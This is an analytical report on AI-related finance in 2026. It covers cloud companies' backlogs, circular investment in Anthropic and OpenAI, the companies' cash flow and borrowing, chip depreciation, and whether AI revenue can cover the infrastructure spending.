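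A supplier that invests in its own customers can make its results look better than they are. Suppose Larkfield buys $10 million of shares in a start-up, which spends the $10 million on Larkfield's computing. Larkfield gets its $10 million back but spends $6 million providing the computing, so its cash falls by $6 million. Its profit rises by $4 million, because the $10 million it received counts as revenue, while the $10 million it paid for the shares counts as an investment, not an expense. If the start-up later fails, Larkfield writes off the shares and has lost $6 million overall. If the start-up finds customers of its own, the shares keep their value and the start-up can pay for its next order with those customers' money.

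The sums in the real deals limit how much of the backlog this can explain. The $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia was at most half of Anthropic's original Azure commitment and is a third of the $44.9 billion minimum in the recent filing. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones. Even the full $25 billion would cover only 23% of what Anthropic must pay Amazon. Most of the money has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

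Circular funding can also take forms other than buying shares. Rijo found that Alphabet's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake, though this is only 3% of the backlog. A larger concern is that OpenAI and Anthropic may pay their bills by selling shares, whoever buys them. The cloud companies would still receive the money, but the orders would then reflect investors' enthusiasm for AI as much as demand from its users.

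### Whether the demand is real

Defenders of the spending reply that end users want more computing than they can get. Evans (2026), in *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion*, accuses critics of ignoring a "broad and diverse customer set". Google says that nearly 90% of the hundred largest US companies use its Gemini Enterprise product, though it doesn't say how much they spend. Amazon lists Uber and Pinterest, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, among the companies that have committed to its Trainium AI chips.

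The backlog figures partly support Evans. In September 2025, according to S&P Global, Microsoft had $392 billion of orders, AWS $200 billion and Google Cloud $155 billion, a total of $747 billion. A year later the total was $1,816 billion, an increase of $1,069 billion. If all their contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic in the table above date from that year, the two developers would account for most of the increase, between $664 billion and $743 billion, or 62% to 70%. Orders from other customers would then have grown by between $326 billion and $405 billion, or around half, which is fast for businesses of this size.

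There is also good evidence of a shortage of cloud capacity. All three cloud companies said in late October that they couldn't add capacity as fast as customers were signing for it, and Amazon said customers took new capacity almost as soon as it was installed. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Synergy Research figures cited in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026). Matt Britzman, the Hargreaves Lansdown analyst, told City AM that cloud companies could still rent out six-year-old A100 chips. Customers would have little reason to rent chips that old if AI developers were ordering capacity that nobody needed.

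But the developers account for much of the demand behind the shortage. If they are buying ahead of their own sales, a chip shortage today is little evidence of how full the buildings will be in 2030. Some analysts argue that the developers' recent slowdown reflects scarce capacity and more efficient algorithms, not weaker demand, according to a summary on the Chinese financial site 中财网. Scarce capacity would support the companies' case. More efficient algorithms could strengthen or weaken it, because a developer that needs less computing for each task will fill its contracted capacity only if customers ask for many more tasks.

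Anthropic's accounts should be one of the clearest tests of whether customers will pay for the commitments. As a listed company, it would have to report each quarter how much cash came from customers and how much from selling shares or borrowing. If customers' money covers most of the $70.7 billion due by September 2027, the orders reflect real use. The suppliers' backlog depends on investors continuing to fund it if Anthropic has to raise most of the money from them.

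The cloud companies could help by reporting their backlog without the two developers, as Microsoft did for OpenAI. Circular investment could not easily explain growth in that figure. Changes to existing contracts would also be informative because a developer short of customers would probably ask to cut its minimums or spread them over more years before it missed a payment.

Rental prices, particularly for older chips, may give the earliest sign of how broad demand is. The shortage should ease as the data centres now under construction open. If demand is broad, older chips will stay in use and prices will fall only gradually. If developers have ordered too much, they will try to pass on capacity they can't use, and the oldest chips will stand idle first.

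## Whether the companies have the cash to pay

A cloud company earns money from its orders only as it delivers, but has to pay for much of the capacity first. At least three of the five companies have recently spent more than their businesses brought in. Amazon's free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion for the year to September 2026, and Alphabet's was negative $9.1 billion for the September quarter. Oracle's was already slightly negative in its year to May 2025. Amazon and Alphabet are very profitable and can still borrow. Microsoft started the boom with more cash and less debt than Oracle, which depends much more on lenders and on a few large customers.

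### When the payments fall due

Amazon publishes the most detailed payment schedule. Its accounts list $439.7 billion of commitments at the end of 2025, including debts and leases already on its balance sheet. The right-hand column below covers only leases that had not yet begun and unconditional purchases, the two categories in Nikkei's count.

| Due in | All commitments ($bn) | Uncommenced leases and purchases ($bn) |
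|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 51.7 | 25.7 |
| 2027 | 46.3 | 18.0 |
| 2028 | 36.1 | 13.6 |
| 2029 | 32.0 | 13.2 |
| 2030 | 32.2 | 13.3 |
| After 2030 | 241.5 | 97.2 |
| Total | 439.7 | 181.1 |

More than half of each total falls due after 2030. Amazon's payments for 2026 came to 37% of its 2025 operating cash flow of $139.5 billion, so these commitments alone would not have made its free cash flow negative.

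Amazon's schedule of commitments leaves out open orders that the company can generally cancel. In February Amazon planned $200 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, but only $19.9 billion of its unconditional purchases fell due that year, so most of the planned spending was still optional at the start of the year. Less of it may be optional now, because Amazon's listed commitments had grown to about $650 billion by mid-year.

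Alphabet has to pay sooner, with $200.7 billion of its $811 billion of commitments at the end of June due within twelve months. 智通财经's *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速！* (2026) describes the commitments as separate from the company's capital expenditure budget, but adding the two would count many servers twice, because Alphabet's payment for a server it ordered earlier is capital expenditure. Its payments for electricity mostly reduce cash from operations.

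Of Meta's $454.5 billion in non-cancelable contracts, $121.4 billion (27%) is due in 2027. The schedules are only roughly comparable, as Sean (2026) also notes in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*.

### Amazon and Alphabet

The table below combines results from Amazon (2026) with Alphabet's figures from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet's cash from operations for the year is the sum of its free cash flow and four quarters of capital expenditure.

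| Year to September 2026 ($bn) | Amazon | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 168.3 | 179.5 |
| Capital expenditure | 210.7 | 159.8 |
| Free cash flow | −42.4 | 19.7 |
| Capital expenditure in the September quarter | 75.9 | 51.4 |
| Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | About 220 | 195 to 205 |

Amazon's cash from operations rose by $37.6 billion in a year, but its capital expenditure rose by $94.8 billion, or about $2.50 for each extra dollar of operating cash. Its free cash flow had already fallen from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025, well before it turned negative.

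陈 reported that free cash flow was negative at both companies in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time since Alphabet went public in Alphabet's case. Rijo described the September quarter as Alphabet's second negative quarter in a row, which supports the claim about Alphabet. Alphabet still had a surplus of about $4.3 billion for the first half, because its first-quarter surplus was larger than its second-quarter shortfall.

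Amazon's free cash flow was almost certainly negative in the third quarter, but its press releases lead with twelve-month totals, so the quarterly figure has to be estimated. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, gives capital expenditure of $75.9 billion for those three months. To cover that, Amazon would have needed to generate 45% of its operating cash for the whole year in that one quarter. If operating cash was spread evenly over the year, the quarter brought in $42 billion, leaving a shortfall of about $34 billion.

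Alphabet's cash shortfall barely shows in its profit. Operating income rose 30% to $40.6 billion in the September quarter, after a deduction of only $8.4 billion for depreciation, which spreads the cost of property and equipment over the years they are used. The cash figures include the full $51.4 billion that Alphabet spent on new property and equipment. Depreciation will keep rising as more of the new equipment comes into use, which will reduce later profit.

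Some of the shortfall may be temporary. Changes in items such as unpaid customer bills, tax and inventory reduced Alphabet's cash by $17.4 billion during the quarter, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. Without that reduction, free cash flow would have been about $8.4 billion. Alphabet put $3.2 billion into inventory, possibly to support its growing sales of AI chip systems, and it should recover that money if the systems sell.

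But Alphabet's free cash flow will probably be negative in the last quarter of 2026 as well, because the company has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in those three months to meet its plan. Its operations would have produced only $59.7 billion in the September quarter even without the $17.4 billion drain. Alphabet's spending for the year is on course to be more than double its 2025 total of about $91 billion.

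Both companies plan to spend significantly more in 2027. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that it could afford to, and forecast that AWS would grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years. For Amazon, a simple calculation shows how fast cash from operations must grow to keep up. If cash from operations grows at a rate g and capital expenditure at a rate h, the yearly shortfall stays the same when:

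168.3 × g = 210.7 × h, or g = 1.25 × h

If Amazon raises capital expenditure by 20%, its cash from operations must grow by 25% to keep the shortfall at $42 billion. In the latest year, cash from operations grew by 29% and capital expenditure by 82%. Another 29% rise in cash from operations would support a 23% rise in capital expenditure without widening the shortfall.

陈 reports a market forecast of $769 billion for the five companies' combined capital expenditure in 2026, nearly twice the 2025 figure, and says spending could reach $1 trillion in 2027. Amazon and Alphabet account for about $420 billion of the 2026 total.

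### Microsoft and Oracle

Microsoft and Oracle both rent data centres and sell a lot of computing to OpenAI, but their annual reports for fiscal 2025 show that their finances were very different before the largest spending increases. That fiscal year ended in June for Microsoft and in May for Oracle.

| Fiscal 2025 ($bn) | Microsoft | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 281.7 | 57.4 |
| Cash from operations | 136.2 | 20.8 |
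| Capital expenditure | 64.6 | 21.2 |
| Free cash flow | 71.6 | −0.4 |
| Cash and short-term investments | 94.6 | 11.2 |
| Borrowings | 43.2 | 92.6 |

Microsoft turned 48% of its revenue into cash from operations, and Oracle 36%. Subtracting Morgan Stanley's ratios of capital expenditure to revenue, given earlier, shows roughly what would be left if those shares stayed the same:

| Free cash flow as a share of revenue | Microsoft | Oracle |
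|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | 48% − 33% = 15% | 36% − 76% = −40% |
| Fiscal 2027 | 48% − 50% = −2% | 36% − 115% = −79% |

On these assumptions, Microsoft pays for its own expansion in fiscal 2026 and roughly breaks even in 2027. Oracle has a cash shortfall of 40 cents for every dollar of revenue in 2026 and 79 cents in 2027. Its actual shortfall may be smaller because some customers pay for their chips in advance, which adds to cash from operations.

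Leases would take a larger share of Oracle's cash than of Microsoft's. If Oracle's $261 billion of leases that have not yet started ran for 15 years with equal payments, the rent would be about $17 billion a year, or 84% of its cash from operations in fiscal 2025. On the same terms, Microsoft's $329 billion of such leases would cost about $22 billion a year, or 16% of its cash from operations. Oracle's revenue should be much higher by the time it pays the full rent, because it is renting the buildings to serve customers who have already signed contracts. But if one of its largest customers paid late, the rest of Oracle's business could not cover that rent for long.

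The rent comparison makes Microsoft's position look more secure than it is, because it leaves out chip orders. Still, Microsoft could borrow for several years before its debt, relative to the size of its business, approached Oracle's. At the end of fiscal 2025, Microsoft's borrowings equalled about four months of its cash from operations, while Oracle's equalled nearly four and a half years of its own.

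According to 陈, Morgan Stanley expected free cash flow in 2026 to be close to zero or negative at Amazon, Oracle and Meta. Meta began 2026 in a stronger position than Oracle, having generated $115.8 billion of cash from operations and $43.6 billion of free cash flow in 2025. But its contract payments due in 2027 now exceed its entire operating cash flow for 2025. Unless its advertising business keeps growing, Meta will have to use savings or borrow.

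### Where the extra money comes from

Most of the new money is debt. Ma reported that, by S&P Global's count, the large cloud companies and related businesses such as Nvidia had issued $225 billion of bonds by the middle of 2026, nearly eleven times the total for the same period of 2025. S&P expected $400 billion for the full year. Morgan Stanley forecast nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt worldwide, according to 陈.

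Amazon raised $53.4 billion from long-term debt in the first quarter of 2026, up from $0.7 billion a year earlier. That would more than cover its shortfall for the year to September. The money would last less than five months if the shortfall continued at the faster rate estimated for the September quarter.

Alphabet used to have very little debt but now borrows heavily. Its debt had grown from $16 billion to $100 billion by July, according to Saran (2026) in *Alphabet borrows $100bn to pay for AI investments*. Its long-term debt reached $125.1 billion in September, up from $21.6 billion a year earlier, according to 信報's *Alphabet股價曾瀉逾13% AI風險敞口遠超1萬億美元*.

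That debt is still modest for a company of Alphabet's size, equal to a little over eight months of its cash from operations. At an illustrative 5% rate, interest would be $6.3 billion a year, or about 4% of operating income at the September quarter's pace. Alphabet could carry several times as much debt, but its borrowings can't keep growing nearly sixfold every year.

Alphabet also announced in June that it would sell $80 billion of shares, 陈 reported. Unlike with a loan, Alphabet won't owe interest or have to repay the money, but existing shareholders will own a smaller part of the company. The sale equals about 2% of Alphabet's market value in late October, before it reported results. In the September quarter, Alphabet raised $12.4 billion from new shares and $28.7 billion from notes, a kind of bond, and bought back no stock.

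Alphabet raised $41.1 billion, more than four times the quarter's cash shortfall. It therefore seems to be raising money ahead of its larger bills in 2027, as well as for other uses such as investments in AI developers. A company that raises money early pays more interest, but it's less exposed if raising money becomes harder just before a large payment.

Outside investors may pay for some of the equipment directly. In August Nvidia set up a platform with six institutions, including BlackRock, Blackstone and Goldman Sachs, to finance computing power. 陈 says the target is to attract more than $500 billion from third parties. That is about 65% of the five companies' expected capital expenditure for 2026.

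Renting chips through such a platform would help a cloud company that is short of cash this year, but it would add to the future payments that worry the critics.

### How lenders judge the risk

In July, Moody's described the large technology companies' balance sheets as among the strongest in the corporate world and saw no imminent risk to their investment-grade ratings, according to Ma. An investment-grade rating means the agency considers default unlikely. Moody's also warned that the companies were changing from businesses that needed little equipment into ones that need unprecedented amounts of capital.

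Oracle has the least financial room of the five companies. At the start of 2026, Moody's and S&P both rated it only two steps above junk, the lower part of the rating scale. Both also had a negative outlook on it, meaning a downgrade was more likely than an upgrade. Many funds can't buy junk bonds, so a company downgraded to junk loses some of its lenders just when it needs them. The other four companies were much further from a junk rating.

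By the middle of the year, bond buyers were demanding a wider spread from the large cloud companies, meaning more interest above the yield on risk-free bonds. Investors had previously lent to these companies because of their strong and reliable cash flow, but S&P said they were "growing leery of quickly rising leverage", or debt relative to a company's means.

The companies could face higher interest costs even if their own finances stay sound, because they compete with the US government for bond buyers. The government has a budget deficit close to $2 trillion, and the Federal Reserve is no longer a large buyer. Capital Economics estimated that if borrowing continued at the pace of early 2026, company and government bond sales would be larger relative to the economy than in any year on record outside the pandemic. Joseph Brusuelas, chief economist at the consulting firm RSM, said demand was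 still strong but wouldn't last indefinitely.

Credit default swaps, which insure against a company failing to pay its debts, are a more direct measure of lenders' fears. After Alphabet's October results, the price of a five-year swap on the company rose by 5.3 basis points to 84, 信報 reported. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so insuring $10 million of Alphabet's debt cost $84,000 a year. The price of insuring Meta's and Broadcom's debt also rose.

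A swap price gives a rough estimate of the chance of default. If lenders would recover a share R of their money after a default, the yearly chance p that makes insurance at price s a fair bet is approximately:

p = s ÷ (1 − R)

With s at 0.84% and R at 40%, a common assumption, p is 1.4% a year. Over five years, the probability of default is 1 − (1 − 0.014)^5, or about 7%. The probability investors actually expect is probably lower, since sellers of insurance also want a reward for taking the risk. Even so, 7% is high for a company whose operating profit had just risen by 30%.

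Lenders have reason to be more cautious than shareholders, because a bondholder earns the same interest however well AI does. Gavan Nolan of S&P Global Market Intelligence said that shareholders could make enormous gains if Alphabet's investment paid off, while bondholders would bear losses if things went badly. Nolan said bond investors were watching capital expenditure closely and wanted to know when AI revenue would make free cash flow positive again.

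### The fall in technology shares

Shareholders also reacted badly to the October results. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 13.7% the next day, their largest intraday drop ever, briefly erasing almost $490 billion of market value. Analysts had expected a cash shortfall of $2.7 billion, less than a third of the actual one. Sales growth also disappointed them, although Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that cloud revenue had doubled. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading on worries about its use of cash, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

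A broader fall followed on 5 November, when the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, and feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. Part of the fall therefore had more to do with politics than with whether the companies could pay their bills.

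A lower share price doesn't reduce a company's cash, but it makes raising money by selling new shares more expensive. After a 12% fall, a company has to sell about 14% more shares to raise the same sum. Alphabet can accept that or borrow instead. A company with a weak credit rating has fewer alternatives, and investors who have just lost money on its shares may be less willing to buy its bonds.

If lenders and shareholders both declined to provide more money, the companies would have to cut their spending, which some could do more easily than others. Amazon entered 2026 with few unconditional purchases due that year and could have cancelled or delayed much of its planned spending. Alphabet would find this harder, because the $200.7 billion it owed in the 12 months after June is more than the cash its operations bring in each year. Oracle ordered little equipment in advance, but it can't reduce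 the rent on a data centre once it has signed the lease.

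## Whether AI revenue is catching up with the spending

Borrowing can cover a cash shortfall for some years, but the equipment eventually has to earn back its cost. According to *3,2 Billionen Dollar* (2026), a German version of the November report, the companies' revenue lags far behind their investment in AI infrastructure. That is true in dollars, but the leading AI developers' sales have recently grown by a larger percentage than the spending, from a much smaller base.

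A company's commitments grow when it signs contracts, and it signs them because it expects revenue later. Current revenue that lags spending makes the company borrow more, but doesn't by itself explain why commitments rose. The important comparison is between the revenue needed to pay for the new capacity and the revenue that capacity is likely to bring in.

### What counts as AI revenue

AI revenue can mean what users pay developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, what cloud companies charge for AI computing, or the extra money AI brings in from existing products such as advertising. Adding developers' sales to cloud sales counts some of the same money twice.

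If a customer pays $100 through Amazon's cloud to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and treats Amazon's cut as an expense. Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* puts the usual cut at about 16%, so Amazon records $16. Zinner (2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*) calculated from Anthropic's filing that the company spent 55% of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic rents all of that computing from Amazon, Amazon records another $55. Together, the two companies report $171 of revenue from the customer's $100. Counting Nvidia's chip sales to Amazon would raise the total further.

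In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent about $9 billion of it on computing and infrastructure. Its suppliers report much of that spending as their own revenue. Anthropic agreed to pay one of them, SpaceX, $1.25 billion a month through 2029, or $15 billion a year, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

An investor judging whether AI revenue can cover the cost of the data centres as a whole should count only what end users pay. Cloud revenue is the better measure for a single company such as Oracle, which needs the AI developer to pay its rent, whether the money comes from customers or shareholders.

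AI's contribution to advertising revenue is the hardest to measure because nobody can observe what sales would have been without AI. If a company's advertising revenue grows from $200 billion to $230 billion, AI may have added $10 billion, if revenue would have reached $220 billion anyway, or $30 billion, if it would have stayed flat. The company's accounts look the same in both cases. This uncertainty matters most for Meta, which has little cloud revenue.

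### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Both developers usually quote annualised revenue, or run rate, which projects a recent month's sales over a whole year. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic annualises usage charges from the latest 28 days and subscription charges from one month. A year contains about thirteen 28-day periods, so an extra $1 billion of usage charges in the latest period adds about $13 billion to the run rate. Anthropic cautions that the result is neither a forecast nor revenue under US accounting rules.

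| Annualised revenue ($bn) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 6 (2024) | About 1 |
| August 2025 | | Over 5 |
| Early 2026 | 20 (January) | 14 (February) |
| April 2026 | | 30 |
| July and August 2026 | Over 40 (August) | Over 65 (July) |
| Latest | Almost 50 (September) | 81 (31 October) |
| Expected at the end of 2026 | 70 | 100 |

The OpenAI figures come from Reuters, PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) for August, and Dina's *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (2026) for the end of the year. Anthropic (2025) published its own figures for 2025, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives those for early 2026. Anthropic's July and expected year-end figures come from Reuters.

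At the end of September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion and that its sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put the figure at $50 billion and explained that the earlier one had included partners' share of certain sales. OpenAI normally records only its own share of those sales, but it had added the partners' share because investors wanted a figure they could compare with that of Anthropic, which records the whole price.

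Counting partners' cut of sales affects OpenAI's total much more than Anthropic's. Cloud partners brought in half of Anthropic's revenue last year and kept about 16% of that half, so leaving out their cut would lower Anthropic's total by only 8%. Counting the full value of sales through partners, as Anthropic does, raises OpenAI's total by 40%, so OpenAI must record only a small part of those sales. If it recorded a fifth, for example, customers would be spending $25 billion a year through its partners, and OpenAI would count $5 billion of that.

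The wider measure is more useful for estimating what end users spend. It gives roughly $70 billion a year for OpenAI in September and $81 billion a year for Anthropic in October, a total of $151 billion. Under the companies' own definitions, the total is $131 billion, nearly four times the $34 billion of early 2026.

Quarterly revenue figures are lower but more reliable. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter and Anthropic $11.5 billion. Anthropic's revenue then rose to $17 billion in the third quarter, 1,127% more than a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026). That implies revenue of about $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025.

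However, Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, from 144% in the second (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, barely above the run rate that Anthropic had passed in July, so most of the rise to $81 billion seems to have come in October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), but Anthropic warns investors that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

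Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $536 million in the third, partly because it had too little computing capacity to meet demand. It normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded its plans, so it bought hardware at short notice and at a premium, and took a $5 billion charge. The loss also reflected $2 billion for matching employees' donations. Anthropic would not have needed the extra hardware if it had badly overestimated demand, but one quarter is weak evidence about demand in 2030.

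### Cloud revenue and the growth in spending

Google Cloud's revenue has doubled in a year. Amazon forecasts slower growth for AWS, which is larger. Synergy Research puts cloud infrastructure revenue across all providers at $168 billion in the third quarter, up from about $107 billion a year earlier.

These totals include websites, storage and ordinary business software as well as AI. They also depend less on the AI developers than the backlog does. If Anthropic still spent 55% of its revenue on computing in the third quarter, it spent about $9 billion, equivalent to 6% of Synergy's total. Adding OpenAI's spending would raise the share, but most cloud revenue comes from other customers. The two developers' share will grow as their large contracts begin.

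| | Earlier | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | $1.4 billion | $17 billion | Twelvefold in a year |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $20 billion | Almost $50 billion | 2.5 times in nine months |
| Google Cloud's quarterly revenue | About $15 billion | $30.7 billion | Doubled in a year |
| All cloud infrastructure, quarterly | $107 billion | $168 billion | Up 57% in a year |
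| Largest technology companies' yearly AI spending | About $350 billion | About $700 billion | Doubled in a year |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues have each grown at a faster rate than the large companies' spending, so by that measure revenue is catching up. The gap in dollars, however, is widening. The two companies' combined annualised revenue rose by about $97 billion between early 2026 and the autumn. The large companies' yearly spending rose by about $350 billion from 2025 to 2026, according to Goldman Sachs estimates cited in Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026).

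At some companies, commitments have grown faster than either revenue or spending. Alphabet's purchase commitments rose almost tenfold, from $72.5 billion in 2025 to $707 billion in mid-2026, according to Axios. Its cloud sales don't need to grow as quickly, since most of the contracts are for equipment and power that it will receive over several years.

Construction time also makes the current gap look worse. A data centre earns nothing while it is being built, so this year's revenue comes mainly from capacity that companies paid for in 2025 or before, when they were spending about half as much. To cover the equipment they are buying in 2026, they will need far more revenue than they have now.

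### How much revenue $1 trillion of equipment needs

Suppose the large technology companies spend $1 trillion in one year, about what several banks expect for 2027. They put $600 billion into chips that last five years and $400 billion into buildings that last 20. Spreading each cost evenly over its life gives the yearly depreciation:

$600 billion ÷ 5 + $400 billion ÷ 20 = $120 billion + $20 billion = $140 billion

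Recovering depreciation only returns the original money. Lenders and shareholders also want a return, which this example sets at 8% a year. The annuity formula used earlier for leases, turned round, gives the level yearly payment that repays a sum P over n years with a return of r:

Yearly payment = P × r ÷ [1 − (1 + r)^−n]

This comes to $150 billion for the chips and $41 billion for the buildings. The $191 billion total covers the $140 billion of depreciation and leaves $51 billion for investors.

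The owners also have to pay to run the data centres. If the centres draw 20 gigawatts all year and electricity costs 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, the annual power bill is 20 million kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.07, or about $12 billion. Assuming another $18 billion for staff, repairs and other running costs, the owners need a total of $221 billion a year in cloud revenue, or the same value from using the computers themselves.

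End users have to pay more than that, because AI developers have other costs. If developers spend 55% of their revenue on computing, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, their customers must pay $221 billion ÷ 0.55, or $402 billion a year. The two revenue columns below show the same money at different stages, so adding them would count it twice.

| Life of the chips | Depreciation ($bn a year) | Investors' return ($bn) | Power, staff and repairs ($bn) | Cloud revenue needed ($bn) | End-user revenue needed ($bn) |
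|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 220 | 54 | 30 | 304 | 552 |
| 4 years | 170 | 52 | 30 | 252 | 458 |
| 5 years | 140 | 51 | 30 | 221 | 402 |
| 6 years | 120 | 51 | 30 | 201 | 365 |
| 7 years | 106 | 50 | 30 | 186 | 338 |

If the chips last three years instead of five, users must pay $150 billion more each year, while a seven-year life would save them only $64 billion. The price of power matters much less, since doubling it would add $12 billion to the cloud revenue needed.

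The example also assumes that the owners can sell all their capacity. If a fifth of it goes unsold, they have to charge 25% more for the rest to earn the same amount.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers currently spend about $151 billion a year, or 38% of the $402 billion needed. This comparison overstates the shortfall because cloud companies also rent AI computing to other businesses and use it for search and advertising. But the $402 billion covers only one year's investment, and another trillion dollars the following year would require a similar amount of additional revenue.

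A simpler estimate from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital puts worldwide spending on AI infrastructure at $1.5 trillion in 2026 and the revenue needed to break even at $3 trillion, up from $200 billion in 2023, 陈 reported. The 2023 figure covered revenue over the chips' whole life. If the new one does too, and the chips last five years, the revenue needed is $600 billion a year. Comparing the $3 trillion with one year's AI sales would then overstate the revenue needed fivefold. Scaling the example above up to $1.5 trillion also gives about $600 billion a year.

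### How long the chips stay useful

Companies choose how many years to depreciate their equipment over, within limits their auditors accept, and the choice can change profit by billions of dollars without changing cash. In the example, depreciating the chips over six years instead of five cuts yearly depreciation by $20 billion and raises reported pre-tax profit by the same amount.

In January 2025 Amazon and Meta changed how long they assume their servers will last, in opposite directions. Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of development in AI. Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years, which it expected to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the large cloud companies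 of assuming lives that were too long, which he estimated would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Matt Britzman points out that cloud companies can still rent out six-year-old A100s, which suggests that a chip doesn't become worthless when Nvidia releases a better one. But a company can rent out a chip for six years and still not recover its cost.

A hypothetical chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network. Its owner rents it out 80% of the time, or 7,008 hours a year, and spends 20 cents an hour to run it. If the rent starts at $2.50 an hour and falls by 20% a year, five years of rent, minus running costs, have a present value of $43,000 at an 8% discount rate, so the chip pays for itself. If the rent falls by 35% a year instead, the present value is about $32,000, and the owner loses a fifth of the investment. Even in the fifth year,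 though, the chip earns 45 cents an hour and costs 20 cents to run, so the owner keeps renting it out even though it hasn't recovered its cost.

Rental prices for older chips are therefore better evidence than the fact that they are rented. The current shortage also makes older chips look more durable than they otherwise might, because customers who can't get new chips will take old ones.

Scarce electricity can have the opposite effect. If a data centre can't get more power and a new chip does three times as much work per kilowatt-hour, the owner may replace an old chip that still works, because keeping it means giving up the income from a new one. Owners keep old chips when new ones are scarce and power is plentiful.

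Todd Castagno, who worked on Morgan Stanley's August count, compared the problem to financing cars before anyone has seen what a car can do. "How do we know what that car is worth in five years?" he asked. Investors don't yet have a full cycle to learn from because companies bought most of these chips after 2023.

Depreciation will soon take much more of the companies' profit, even on their own assumptions. Morgan Stanley expects Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Google to record more than $520 billion in depreciation over three years, according to 虎嗅网. Even with the revenue growth the analysts expect, it would rise from 4% of revenue to 28% at Oracle and from 9% to 19% at Meta. Some of Oracle's increase may replace rent or other expenses, but the company will need much higher revenue to keep its profit from falling.

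### Optimistic and pessimistic forecasts

The forecasts in the table above put the two developers' combined run rate at $170 billion at the end of 2026. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, which is the clearest example of the longer-term optimistic case. PitchBook (2026), a data firm that covers private companies, calculated that this valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) of 40% to 50%. PitchBook estimated the margin at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. If it fell below 35%, PitchBook's estimate of the company's fair value would drop by 70% to 81%.

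Reaching that range from $81 billion would take growth of roughly 47% to 58% a year. Anthropic has been growing far faster than that, but few companies have kept up such a rate for four years from so large a base.

The table below compares Anthropic's revenue with the $451.6 billion of purchase and lease commitments it expects to incur between October 2026 and the end of 2030. The rows for no growth and 20% growth are illustrations, because pessimists more often warn of a slowdown than publish a revenue figure.

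| Yearly growth from $81 billion | Revenue in 2030 ($bn) | Total revenue, October 2026 to December 2030 ($bn) | Commitments as a share of that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 344 | 131% |
| 20% | 161 | 520 | 87% |
| 50% | 373 | 920 | 49% |

If Anthropic's revenue didn't grow, it could not cover the company's existing commitments, even with no other costs. If revenue grew by 20% a year, it could, but only 13% would be left for staff, the cloud partners' cut and other costs. Revenue has to grow by about 44% a year to hold the commitments at 55% of revenue. At 50% growth, the share of revenue shown in the table is probably too low, because Anthropic would need more computing than it has ordered so far.

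Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for computing in the twelve months to September 2027. For that to equal 55% of its revenue again, the company would have to earn about $129 billion in those twelve months, well above its October run rate. If revenue grew steadily, the annual rate would have to rise from $81 billion to around $175 billion by September 2027.

Mowshowitz calculated from the filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. The $131 billion could pay Anthropic's bills for more than a year, but it came overwhelmingly from investors.

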